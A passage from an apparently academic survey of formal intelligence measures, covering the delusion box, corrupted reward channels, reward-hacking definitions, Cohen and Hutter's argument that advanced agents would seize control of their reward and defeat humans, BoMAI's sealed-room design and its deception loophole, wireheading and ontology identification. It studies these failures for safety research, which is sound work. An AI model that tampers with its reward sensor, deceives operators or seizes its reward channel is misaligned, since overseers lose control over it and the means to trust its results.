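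Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* has no lasting use for the box. It tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its own prior, because an improbable history rules out many candidate environments. The box shows only what the agent has programmed it to show, so the agent can learn at most that it has a box. To learn more, it has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, finds this too narrow, because people will want agents for purposes other than gathering knowledge.

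Hibbard also remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. For the reinforcement-learning agent, the inequality is simple algebra, but they do not prove that the agent will come to believe in the box. They assume that it has explored until *P* is high enough for the argument. Hibbard adds that exploration can bring *P* as close to 1 as one likes, but a reward maximiser may stop exploring before then. The box is also unusually convenient because it is free, works at once and carries no risk.

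In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output 0. The reward is then 1 for exactly as long as the original code survives, so the best reward-maximising agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Such an agent might need considerable skill to foresee and avoid threats, but it would use none of that skill on the task its designers intended.

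Υ counts the box and the inner environment as a single environment. A reward of 1 at every step would exceed Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, but limiting the reward at step *k* to 2<sup>−*k*</sup> keeps the total within it. With this limit, an agent that uses the box from the first step has a value of 1, the highest possible, and an agent that ignores the box and earns 60% of the available reward has a value of 0.6.

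### Separating true reward from observed reward

Ring and Orseau's model does not represent what the designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) does. Its co-authors include Orseau as well as Legg and Hutter, the inventors of Υ, who thus helped to formalise how the measure's reward signal can be misleading. The model covers deliberate tampering, bugs, faulty sensors and badly chosen rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

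The world in this model has a finite number of states. Each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designers want. A corruption function *C* turns it into the observed reward, the number the agent receives:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

*C* leaves the true reward unchanged in an ordinary state but turns every true reward into 1 in the shower. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less total true reward it earns than the best policy would if it knew exactly which world it was in.

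Ranking agents by observed reward can give a different order from ranking them by true reward. In an invented example with ten steps, a robot that works earns a true and observed reward of 0.6 per step, and a robot that rests earns nothing. A robot that tampers with its sensor earns nothing for the first *t* steps, while it gains access to the sensor. At each remaining step, its observed reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

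| Steps needed to tamper (*t*) | Observed total: tamperer | Observed total: worker | True total: tamperer | True total: worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When tampering takes one step, the tamperer receives an observed reward of 9 and the worker receives 6, but the tamperer's true reward is 0 and the worker's is still 6. Dividing every reward by ten brings the totals under Legg and Hutter's cap. The environment then adds 0.9 times its weight to the tamperer's Υ and 0.6 times its weight to the worker's.

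Tampering earns more than working only if 10 − *t* is greater than 6, so *t* has to be below 4. At *t* = 6, the agent with the highest observed reward also has the highest true reward, and Υ ranks the agents as the designers would want. Whether the measure is misleading therefore depends on how many steps tampering takes in the environments the designers care about, and on how long the agent runs. Over 100 steps the worker earns 60, so tampering earns more whenever it takes fewer than 40 steps. A maximiser that is going to tamper will start immediately, since each step of work earns 0.6 but replaces a later step worth 1.

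### What it takes to do well despite corruption

Suppose an agent wanted true reward and treated the observed reward only as a clue to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that it would still get nowhere without some assumption about the corruption. Their no-free-lunch theorem considers a class of worlds 𝓜 that includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. For any policy π, the worst-case regret over that class satisfies

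$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi})$$

In words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a state with true reward *x* has true reward 1 − *x* instead, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. In the mirror world of the robot with ten steps, working has a true reward of 0.4 a step, and both the tampering and the time afterwards have a true reward of 1 a step. With *t* = 1, the worker's true total is 6 in the original world and 4 in the mirror world, and the tamperer's is 0 and 10. Each pair adds up to 10 because the two true rewards for each step add up to 1.

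A robot that always works has a regret of 0 in the original world and 6 in its mirror image. For a robot that always tampers, these values are swapped. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between working and tampering has an expected regret of 3 in both worlds, and no policy has a lower expected regret in both.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is good. In practice, the theorem means that a designer has to specify how the two are related. Everitt and colleagues begin with seemingly generous assumptions. Some states are known to be safe, and at most *q* of the others are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and many states have a high true reward.

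Everitt and colleagues show that even these conditions are not enough. They construct a class of worlds that meets all of them, with no more than two corrupt states, in which an agent maximising observed reward has almost the highest regret possible. With ten risky states, it loses up to 0.9 of a possible 1 per step. More unexpectedly, so does an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward as evidence, as value reinforcement learning does. After exploring, this agent settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs. But in some other world in the class, that state is among the worst and the agent's observations are the same, so it can't tell the two worlds apart.

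In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it cannot check whether a corrupt state's high reward is real. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state from another, as the household robot could by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. They prove that such an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can check each one either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case it can take a majority vote, because at most *q* of the answers are wrong. If one state may be corrupt, checking from three states is enough. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time.

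They think careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory could meet this condition, and so could stories, which describe many situations from many places. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable because the supervisor's actions mostly give information about nearby states. But cross-checking helps only an agent that cares about the answer. If the household robot learns from a story that the shower is worthless and steps out, it loses observed reward, so its Υ falls.

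When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can do better if it doesn't always seek the highest observed reward. A *quantilising agent* visits every state, lists those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and chooses one of them at random. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably choose a good one. Under the generous assumptions above, Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps average regret to about 0.06 per step.

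They tried this on a small grid where one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9 that was genuine. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 0.924 | 0.009 |
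| Quantilising agent, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The observed rewards differ by about 1%, but the true rewards differ by a factor of more than 80. A measure based on observed reward would rank Q-learning slightly higher. But the quantilising agent was unreliable. Its true reward varied a great deal between runs, and with only one goal tile it averaged 0.049 at the same threshold.

All these results assume that the corruption in a given state never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions alter the corruption function, for example through Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Their positive theorems therefore do not show that an agent could resist such a box.

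### When a proxy cannot mislead

A designer might hope to find an observed reward that is imperfect but harmless, so that more of it never means less of the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when this is possible. They call the reward that the agent optimises a proxy, and say that a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Writing *J*₁ and *J*₂ for the expected totals under the two rewards, this means that for some policies π and π′

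$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, because skipping a rewarded room loses at least as much true reward as cleaning the kitchen can add.

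This proxy is harmless only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. If it cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 under both rewards. If it cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, it earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the second is better under the true reward.

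Skalse and colleagues show that this happens in general. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected total. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one total and lower the other. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, however, there is always at least one unhackable pair of rewards that meets neither condition.

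The theorem applies to any world with finitely many states and actions, but it guarantees only that a bad comparison exists between some policies, not that an agent will ever act on it. If tampering takes the ten-step robot six steps, for example, a maximiser works instead. The rewards are still hackable, because tampering has an observed total of 4 and a true total of 0, while working for three steps and then resting totals 1.8 on both measures. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, but they chose it because optimisation is hard to predict and an agent may pass through many policies on its way to a good one.

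*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a user would worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the robot's base policy is to work half the time and rest the other half, earning a total true reward of 3. If tampering takes one step, the best policy for the proxy earns a total true reward of 0, so the proxy is hackable. If tampering takes six steps, the best policy is to work, which earns 6, so the proxy is not hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and proves that the reward functions it constructs are not hackable in this sense. The drawback of the weaker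 requirement is that whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the base policy and on how many steps tampering takes.

### Whether advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent in the real world would probably discover how to tamper with its reward and decide to do it, which none of these theorems shows. They reason that people send a reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove it wrong.

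In one thought experiment, a person inspects a house every evening and types a cleanliness score into a computer, and an agent receives that score as its reward. The reward might depend on the state of the house or on the score in the computer's memory, and both hypotheses fit every reward so far. The agent can test them by changing the score once while the house is dirty. If the reward follows the changed score, only the memory hypothesis fits the evidence, and an agent that plans to maximise its future reward now has a reason to take and keep control of the memory.

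The rest of the argument depends on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, and it must weigh the benefits of learning sensibly against the downsides. It must have no strong initial bias against the memory hypothesis, and the experiment must require little sacrifice. These four assumptions give the agent a reason to intervene, and the other two make it likely to succeed. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any winnable game. Here, the weaker opponents are the people trying to take back their computer. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning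 agent.

Some alignment researchers reject the starting point, arguing that training by reward shapes what an agent does without necessarily making it want reward. A monk may understand that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that an agent that ignores where its reward comes from cannot do some tasks well. For example, an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what produces reward in each game and then do it, whatever its deeper motives are. This shows that a very general agent must be *able* to pursue reward deliberately, but not that it will do so when it could take over the reward channel, which is the case in dispute. AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, so it cannot refuse a greater reward for the sake of something else, as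 the monk does.

Cohen accepts that an agent which has only ever seen chessboards would probably have a strong bias against the memory hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth and a computer running chess games on it. He expects advanced agents to model the real world, where this advantage largely disappears. The argument also assumes that the agent loses little by experimenting. This is doubtful for an agent that plans only a short way ahead, because even a brief experiment uses up much of the time it cares about.

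Two years earlier, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) had designed an agent around this last point, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types replies and gives the rewards. It communicates only by printing text on a screen, and it tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before its words can affect anything outside the room, so power over the outside world is of no use to it. In terms of the ten-step example, any tampering that has to go through the outside world takes longer than the ten steps available.

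Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe a loophole in their own design. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is really the number stored in the computer (the memory hypothesis), and that an operator could be tricked into starting a process that changes the number after the episode ends. To discourage this hypothesis, they give each world-model a lower prior weight the more memory it needs to simulate events during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is closed should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. If each additional memory cell halves the weight, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

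The first main theorem about BoMAI shows that it will eventually collect at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor who guides its exploration, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities it considers. The second shows that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will almost certainly come to rely only on models that give it no reason to interfere with the outside world. This assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that does give it such a reason needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for that assumption is indirect. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and it guarantees safety only in the long run. Nobody can build BoMAI as it stands, because it would have to simulate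 the entire world.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call their first result "human-level intelligence", but the result is that BoMAI's reward reaches the human level. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing one, and it gains from being correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators who later discover a mistake could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and so gradually become better judges. They regard deception inside the room as a failure that people could survive and correct. The sealed room protects the outside world, but an answer that only looks right can still earn full reward, so the reward doesn't reliably measure whether BoMAI has solved the problem.

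## Scoring what happens in the world instead of the reward signal

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent learns its task from reward, and the evaluator adds up that reward to get the score. A measure that scores outcomes directly needs another way for the agent to learn its goal, and the evaluator has to look at something other than the agent's rewards. Several researchers have replaced reward with an explicit goal or a utility function, but in most of their proposals the score still depends on the agent's own history.

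### Giving the goal its own symbol

Legg and Hutter's formula has no symbol for goals. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, adds one. He wanted a measure that would suit people and practical AI systems, which are general to some extent but also specialised for particular goals and surroundings. He calls it pragmatic general intelligence, and restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) as

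$$\Pi(\pi) := \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g,\mu)\, \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, which need not depend on Kolmogorov complexity. The weight of goal *g* in that environment is γ(*g*, μ), so cheering up patients can have a large weight in a hospital and none in an empty desert. *T* is a stretch of time, and τ is 1 if *T* is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect during *T*, where the goal determines the rewards.

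The agent also receives the goal as an input, alongside its observations and rewards. Under Υ, an agent may score low only because it never worked out what the task was. Telling it the goal rules out this explanation, but only if the agent can understand the goal as stated. Legg and Hutter chose reward partly because many agents cannot understand a stated goal.

Suppose the only environment is a hospital ward, and the two goals are cheering up the patients and keeping the floor clean. Agent A achieves the first goal to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.1. Agent B achieves them to degrees 0.5 and 0.8.

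| Weights of the two goals | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

A ranks higher only if the first goal has a weight above 7/11, or about 0.64. Each agent behaves the same way in both rows, so the goal weights alone determine the ranking. If A had been better at both goals, it would have ranked higher under any weights, but agents with different strengths can't be ranked until somebody chooses the weights.

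Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any real-world intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. If so, there is little reason to expect one ranking to serve every purpose. Anyone who reports such a score still has to defend its weights. Υ involves a similar choice less visibly, because 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> fixes the weight of every combination of a world and a reward rule.

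Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides each achievement by the amount of computation it took. If B in the second row uses twice as much computation as A, its score falls to 0.355, still above A's 0.34. If it uses three times as much, its score falls to 0.24, below A's. A separate quantity, intellectual breadth, is the entropy of an agent's achievements after they are scaled to add up to 1. With equal weights and equal computation, A's breadth is 0.47 bits and B's is 0.96. An agent that achieves both goals to a degree of only 0.01 has a breadth of 1 bit, the maximum for two goals, because breadth measures how evenly an agent's abilities are spread, not how great they are.

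Goertzel defines a goal as a function that turns a finite stretch of the agent's history into a reward. If the goal is for the camera to show smiles, the agent can fully achieve it by putting a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera.

### Any utility function over histories

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* points out that Legg and Hutter's method works just as well with a general utility function in place of total reward. In the notation of Υ, the generalised measure is

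$$I_u(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\,u(a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots)\,\big]$$

where *u* can be any function of the complete sequence of actions and observations for which the expectation exists. Kosoy notes two drawbacks. An agent with a naively chosen *u* would be inclined to deceive its own senses, because *u* concerns observations and not the universe itself. And for some choices of *u*, very simple agents are optimal. If *u* is the fraction of the time that the agent moves left, an agent that always moves left gets the highest possible score in every environment without learning anything. A high score therefore indicates intelligence only if *u* is demanding, or if the measure averages over many different goals, as Goertzel's does.

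Wyeth and Hutter work out the mathematics for AIXI. They define the value of policy π under a belief ν about the environment as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u} := \int u \; dP_{\nu^{\pi}}$$

which is the average utility of the histories that π and ν would produce together. Their version of AIXI picks the policy with the highest value when ν is the universal blend ξ. The environment no longer has to supply rewards at all.

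They do require *u* to be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of any history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, so 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that never presses gets nothing.

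Some hypotheses in AIXI's blend stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can remove them all. Researchers have often interpreted the probability these hypotheses leave unassigned as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent total ignorance about what comes next, and they show how to calculate utility in that case by assuming the worst possible continuation.

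The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the end of the interaction means death and no further reward, always choosing the risky action has a value of only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the lowest reward the agent considers possible is 1 per step, the value of always choosing the risky action rises to 4/3. Anyone specifying a utility function for such an agent must therefore assign values to unfinished histories.

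A utility function over histories removes one target for tampering, because the agent no longer has a reward signal to seize. It can also take the agent's actions into account. For example, the hospital could specify that smiles on camera count for nothing once the robot has put a photograph in front of the lens. But somebody would have to anticipate the photograph and every other trick that leads to the same pictures. The utility still cannot depend on what happens to a patient the robot never hears of again.

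### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard looked for a way to make agents care about things they cannot currently see. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness from his mental picture of them, and he does not want to fool himself because a false picture would make him worse at looking after them.

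His model-based utility functions work in the same two steps. The agent first finds the program *q*₀ that best explains its history *h*, taking into account both how well each program fits and how probable it was to begin with. It then works out utility from the internal states of that program:

$$q_0 := \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

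Here ρ(*q*) is a prior that favours short programs, and *z* is a possible sequence of internal states. The agent cannot be sure which states occurred, so it averages over them.

Hibbard uses two small examples to show why such an agent would leave a delusion box alone. In one, the environment holds a hidden value, true or false, for four steps and then replaces it at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the next value. Its sensor normally shows the current value, but the agent can make it show anything. An agent that watches the sensor knows the next value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overrides the sensor loses track of the value and averages 0.5. If utility depended on matching the sensor reading instead of the hidden value, the agent could make the reading match its guess every time and average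 1.

The agent has a reason to keep observing because its environment is random. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, and that his two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. He does prove that the agent will not rewrite its utility function to reward delusion, assuming that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent evaluates any rewrite with its current utility function, which gives it no reason to switch.

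Formally, *u*(*h*) is still a function of the agent's history, and it falls within Wyeth and Hutter's class if future utilities are suitably discounted. But the history is now evidence about the world. A nursing robot with such a utility function can value the probability that its former patient recovered, and prefer the treatment that makes recovery more likely even if it will never learn the result.

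Using *u*(*h*) as the robot's score would be a mistake, however, because the score would depend on the robot's own model. If the model wrongly predicted that every patient recovers, the robot would get a perfect score even if the patients relapsed. Hibbard says that utility would ideally depend on the actual state of the environment, but uses a model because an agent has no direct access to that state.

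A utility function about the world can still favour tampering with the reward signal, because the reward sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a utility function that depends on the state of the environment but gives the highest value to states in which the sensor reports the maximum reward. An agent with this function has as much incentive to subvert the reward signal, which they call "wireheading", as a reward maximiser does. They prove that the incentive disappears if utility depends only on the rest of the state. To define utility that way, the designer has to know which part of the agent's model represents the sensor.

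### Learning the utility function from reward

Hibbard's agent needs a utility function from the start, and people may not be able to write one for a goal as vague as making humans happy. A reward maximiser is easier to instruct, since its users only have to give it more reward when they are more satisfied. Everitt and Hutter try to combine the two approaches in value reinforcement learning, where the agent has several candidate utility functions and uses the reward it observes as evidence about which one is correct.

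Their model covers a single decision. The agent takes action *a*, which leads to state *s*. A principal, the person or program in charge of the reward, sees *s* and gives out its true utility, but the agent may receive a distorted version *r*. *B* stands for the agent's beliefs about states and observed rewards, and *C* for its beliefs about which utility function *u* is the true one. The value of an action is

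$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} u(s) \sum_{r} C(u \mid s, r)\, B(r \mid s)$$

Although this agent adds up the utilities of states, it updates its beliefs about *u* on a reward that it can control, and Everitt and Hutter prove that *V* exactly equals the expected reward. They illustrate this with a chess agent that considers two utility functions. Both give a neutral position a utility of 0, but the first gives a lost game −1 and the second gives it +1. The agent correctly thinks the first is more likely, with a probability of 2/3. If it loses on purpose and rewires its sensor to report a reward of 1, it becomes certain that losing was good, because only the second function fits a reward of 1 for a lost game. That plan has a value of 1, compared with 0 for staying in the neutral position.

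Everitt and Hutter block such plans with a consistency check. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's prediction of the observed reward matches what its beliefs about utility imply:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

With the rewired sensor, the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility give a lost game only a 1/3 chance of being worth 1. The plan therefore fails the check. Losing without touching the sensor passes, and is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −1/3, so the agent stays in the neutral position. For any action that passes, the formula reduces to

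$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u)$$

The agent now chooses between states of the world according to its current beliefs about what is good, and the observed reward is no longer part of what it maximises. It can still learn from the reward it later receives. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a reward maximiser always moved to a state where a distorted signal showed the maximum reward. The agent with the check chose only permitted actions, and under most settings none of these involved a distorted signal.

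The check removes the incentive to tamper but does not rule out every distortion. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass, because both utility functions predict 0 there. The designer also has to give the agent initial beliefs about utility that agree with its predictions of reward whenever the signal is sound. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving these beliefs from a few states where the designer knows nothing is wrong. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation, but Everitt and Hutter do not settle how to do this reliably on a larger scale, or how to extend the proof to an agent that acts more than once. The method also assumes that the signal is sound unless the agent deliberately interferes, so it does not cover the accidental corruption that Everitt and colleagues later considered.

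### Ontology identification

Hibbard's agent and Everitt and Hutter's agent both assign utility to states in a model. A person or procedure has to identify which parts of the model correspond to the things the goal is about. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a description treats as existing. Both the agent and the evaluator face this problem, because goals concern things like money or flourishing humans, while a Legg and Hutter-style environment is just a program.

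To set aside disputes about what people value, Soares considers a goal that seems objective: making as much diamond as possible. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The evaluator has the environment's program and a record of everything the agent did and saw. The program may simulate atoms without labelling any of them "carbon", so the evaluator has to find the carbon atoms before counting them.

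If the program models the world with quantum mechanics, it may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. Soares expects any accurate model of a world with diamonds to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But he thinks the correspondence could be convoluted and have many edge cases.

Soares's definition of diamond is flawed even if the atoms are easy to find. Each molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, has five carbon atoms, one of which is bound to the other four, so the definition counts that one as diamond. A maximiser that could turn carbon into neopentane more than five times as fast as into diamond might fill its surroundings with gas. Being better at reading the program would not correct the definition.

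An agent may also start with a goal that fits its model and then learn that the model was wrong. Peter de Blanc wrote about this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Soares describes as a preliminary examination of a problem that was still open. Suppose the hospital's robot begins with a single variable for whether a patient is cheerful, then replaces it with two, one for how patients feel at the time and one for how they rate their stay afterwards. The two agreed in all its past data, so the original goal doesn't determine which one matters. If one policy would produce 80 good results for feelings at the time and 40 for later ratings, and another would produce 60 for each, then which policy is better depends on which variable "cheerful" refers to.

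Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a specification, which might include text, pictures or recordings, and having the agent search its learned model for something that matches. For a goal about John Smith's health, the specification would have to describe both the man and his health well enough for the agent to identify them. Hibbard accepts that the search may find nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. The approach therefore depends on prior knowledge of the environment. Hibbard thinks this is realistic for agents in the physical world but impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment.

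Kosoy takes a different route and puts the goal's terms into the measure from the beginning. The evaluator supplies a tentative model *D* of the universe, with whatever variables the goal needs, and the universe passes through states υ₁, υ₂ and so on described in those terms. In one version of the measure, the score of a program *Q* is

$$I(Q) := \mathbf{E}\big[\,u(\upsilon_1 \upsilon_2 \dots) \;\big|\; q(\upsilon_t) = Q\,\big]$$

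where *q*(υ<sub>*t*</sub>) is the part of the state at time *t* that makes up the agent. In the version with the fullest model, the universe follows *D* until time *t*, and afterwards it follows laws drawn from a distribution that favours simple programs. This is a real departure from scoring perceptions, since *u* can refer to a patient the agent never sees again. The utility function also keeps its meaning when the laws change, because the variables stay the same. But the evaluator had to choose those variables, and if *D* has only one variable for cheerfulness, the measure cannot register the difference that the hospital's robot discovered.

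Everitt and Hutter still listed ontology identification as an open question in 2016. They add that designers may not understand a model, such as a neural network, well enough even to say which of its states the utility function should favour. Utility functions over histories of actions and perceptions, including those in Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper, avoid the problem because actions and perceptions remain the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. But such functions cannot distinguish between two worlds that look the same to the agent.

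### What an evaluator can inspect

An evaluator can be in a much better position than the agent. Inside a simulation, the evaluator can read the state of the world directly, without a camera. Soares's demand that a measure should look at outcomes then suggests a score such as

$$W(\pi) := \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}\, \mathbf{E}\big[\,u(z_1 z_2 \dots)\,\big]$$

where *p* is a program that simulates an environment, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the internal states it passes through while interacting with π, and *u* lies between 0 and 1. The sum has to run over programs and not over Legg and Hutter's environments, because two programs can give the agent identical perceptions while different things happen inside them. The world where the former patient recovers and the world where the patient relapses are then separate terms with separate utilities.

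In the ward with the camera, suppose *u* is 0.01 for each cycle in which a patient is really smiling. The faithful agent then scores 0.64 and the reward seeker, which put up a photograph, scores 0, the reverse of their order by reward. The photograph doesn't affect the score because *u* doesn't depend on the camera image.

Everitt and Hutter consider the main drawback of agents that maximise a utility function to be that someone has to specify the function by hand, and the same objection applies to *W*. Reading the simulation's state removes errors that come from sensors, but not errors in the evaluator's idea of success. For example, if the program has a variable for each patient's mood, and sedation happens to raise it, an agent that sedates everyone will get a high score even though the evaluator read the variable correctly.

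Direct inspection also works best in environments that the evaluator wrote. Υ covers every computable environment, and nearly all of these lack labelled variables or recognisable objects such as patients or diamonds. An evaluator could restrict the sum to environments with recognisable contents, but the measure would then no longer be universal. Hibbard observes that rewards don't fully avoid this problem, because an environment that accurately tells an agent what it should do already contains a good deal of knowledge about the goal. Legg and Hutter could include every computable environment because they did not require the rewards to represent anything.

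The agent also needs a way to learn *u*. A capable agent that isn't told *u* may score badly on *W* because it was pursuing something else. An evaluator could state the goal, as Goertzel does, or give the agent a reward as a hint but compute the score from the state. A mistake in the reward may then mislead the agent, but it no longer inflates the agent's score.

A mistake in *u* is less dangerous, at least at first, when an evaluator uses *u* to score agents than when an agent maximises it, because the evaluator gives some agents the wrong scores while the agent acts on the mistake. The difference shrinks once developers select or train agents by those scores, because they will then favour agents that exploit the mistake.

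Outside a simulation, evaluators cannot read the state of the world either. To find out whether a real nursing robot's patients recovered, the hospital would have to examine or call them, which again means relying on observations. These observations can still be better evidence than the robot's camera, because the robot may be unable to influence a call made weeks later to a patient it will never meet again.

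## Scoring task success or robustness instead of average reward

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, and an examiner scores every task between 0 and 1. Agent A scores 0.75 on all ten. Agent B scores 1.0 on six of them and 0.2 on the other four. Which agent did better depends on how the examiner combines the scores:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.75 | 0.68 | A |
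| Tasks with a score of at least 0.8 | 0 | 6 | B |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.7 | 10 | 6 | A |
| Worst score | 0.75 | 0.2 | A |

Υ is a weighted mean of an agent's scores across tasks. A mean is suitable when a gain on one task can make up for a loss on another. A translation agency cannot sell a document that is three-quarters correct, so it would rather count the documents that pass, and someone buying an autopilot would look at its worst flight. When passes are counted, the ranking depends partly on the pass mark, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 can reverse the order of two agents.

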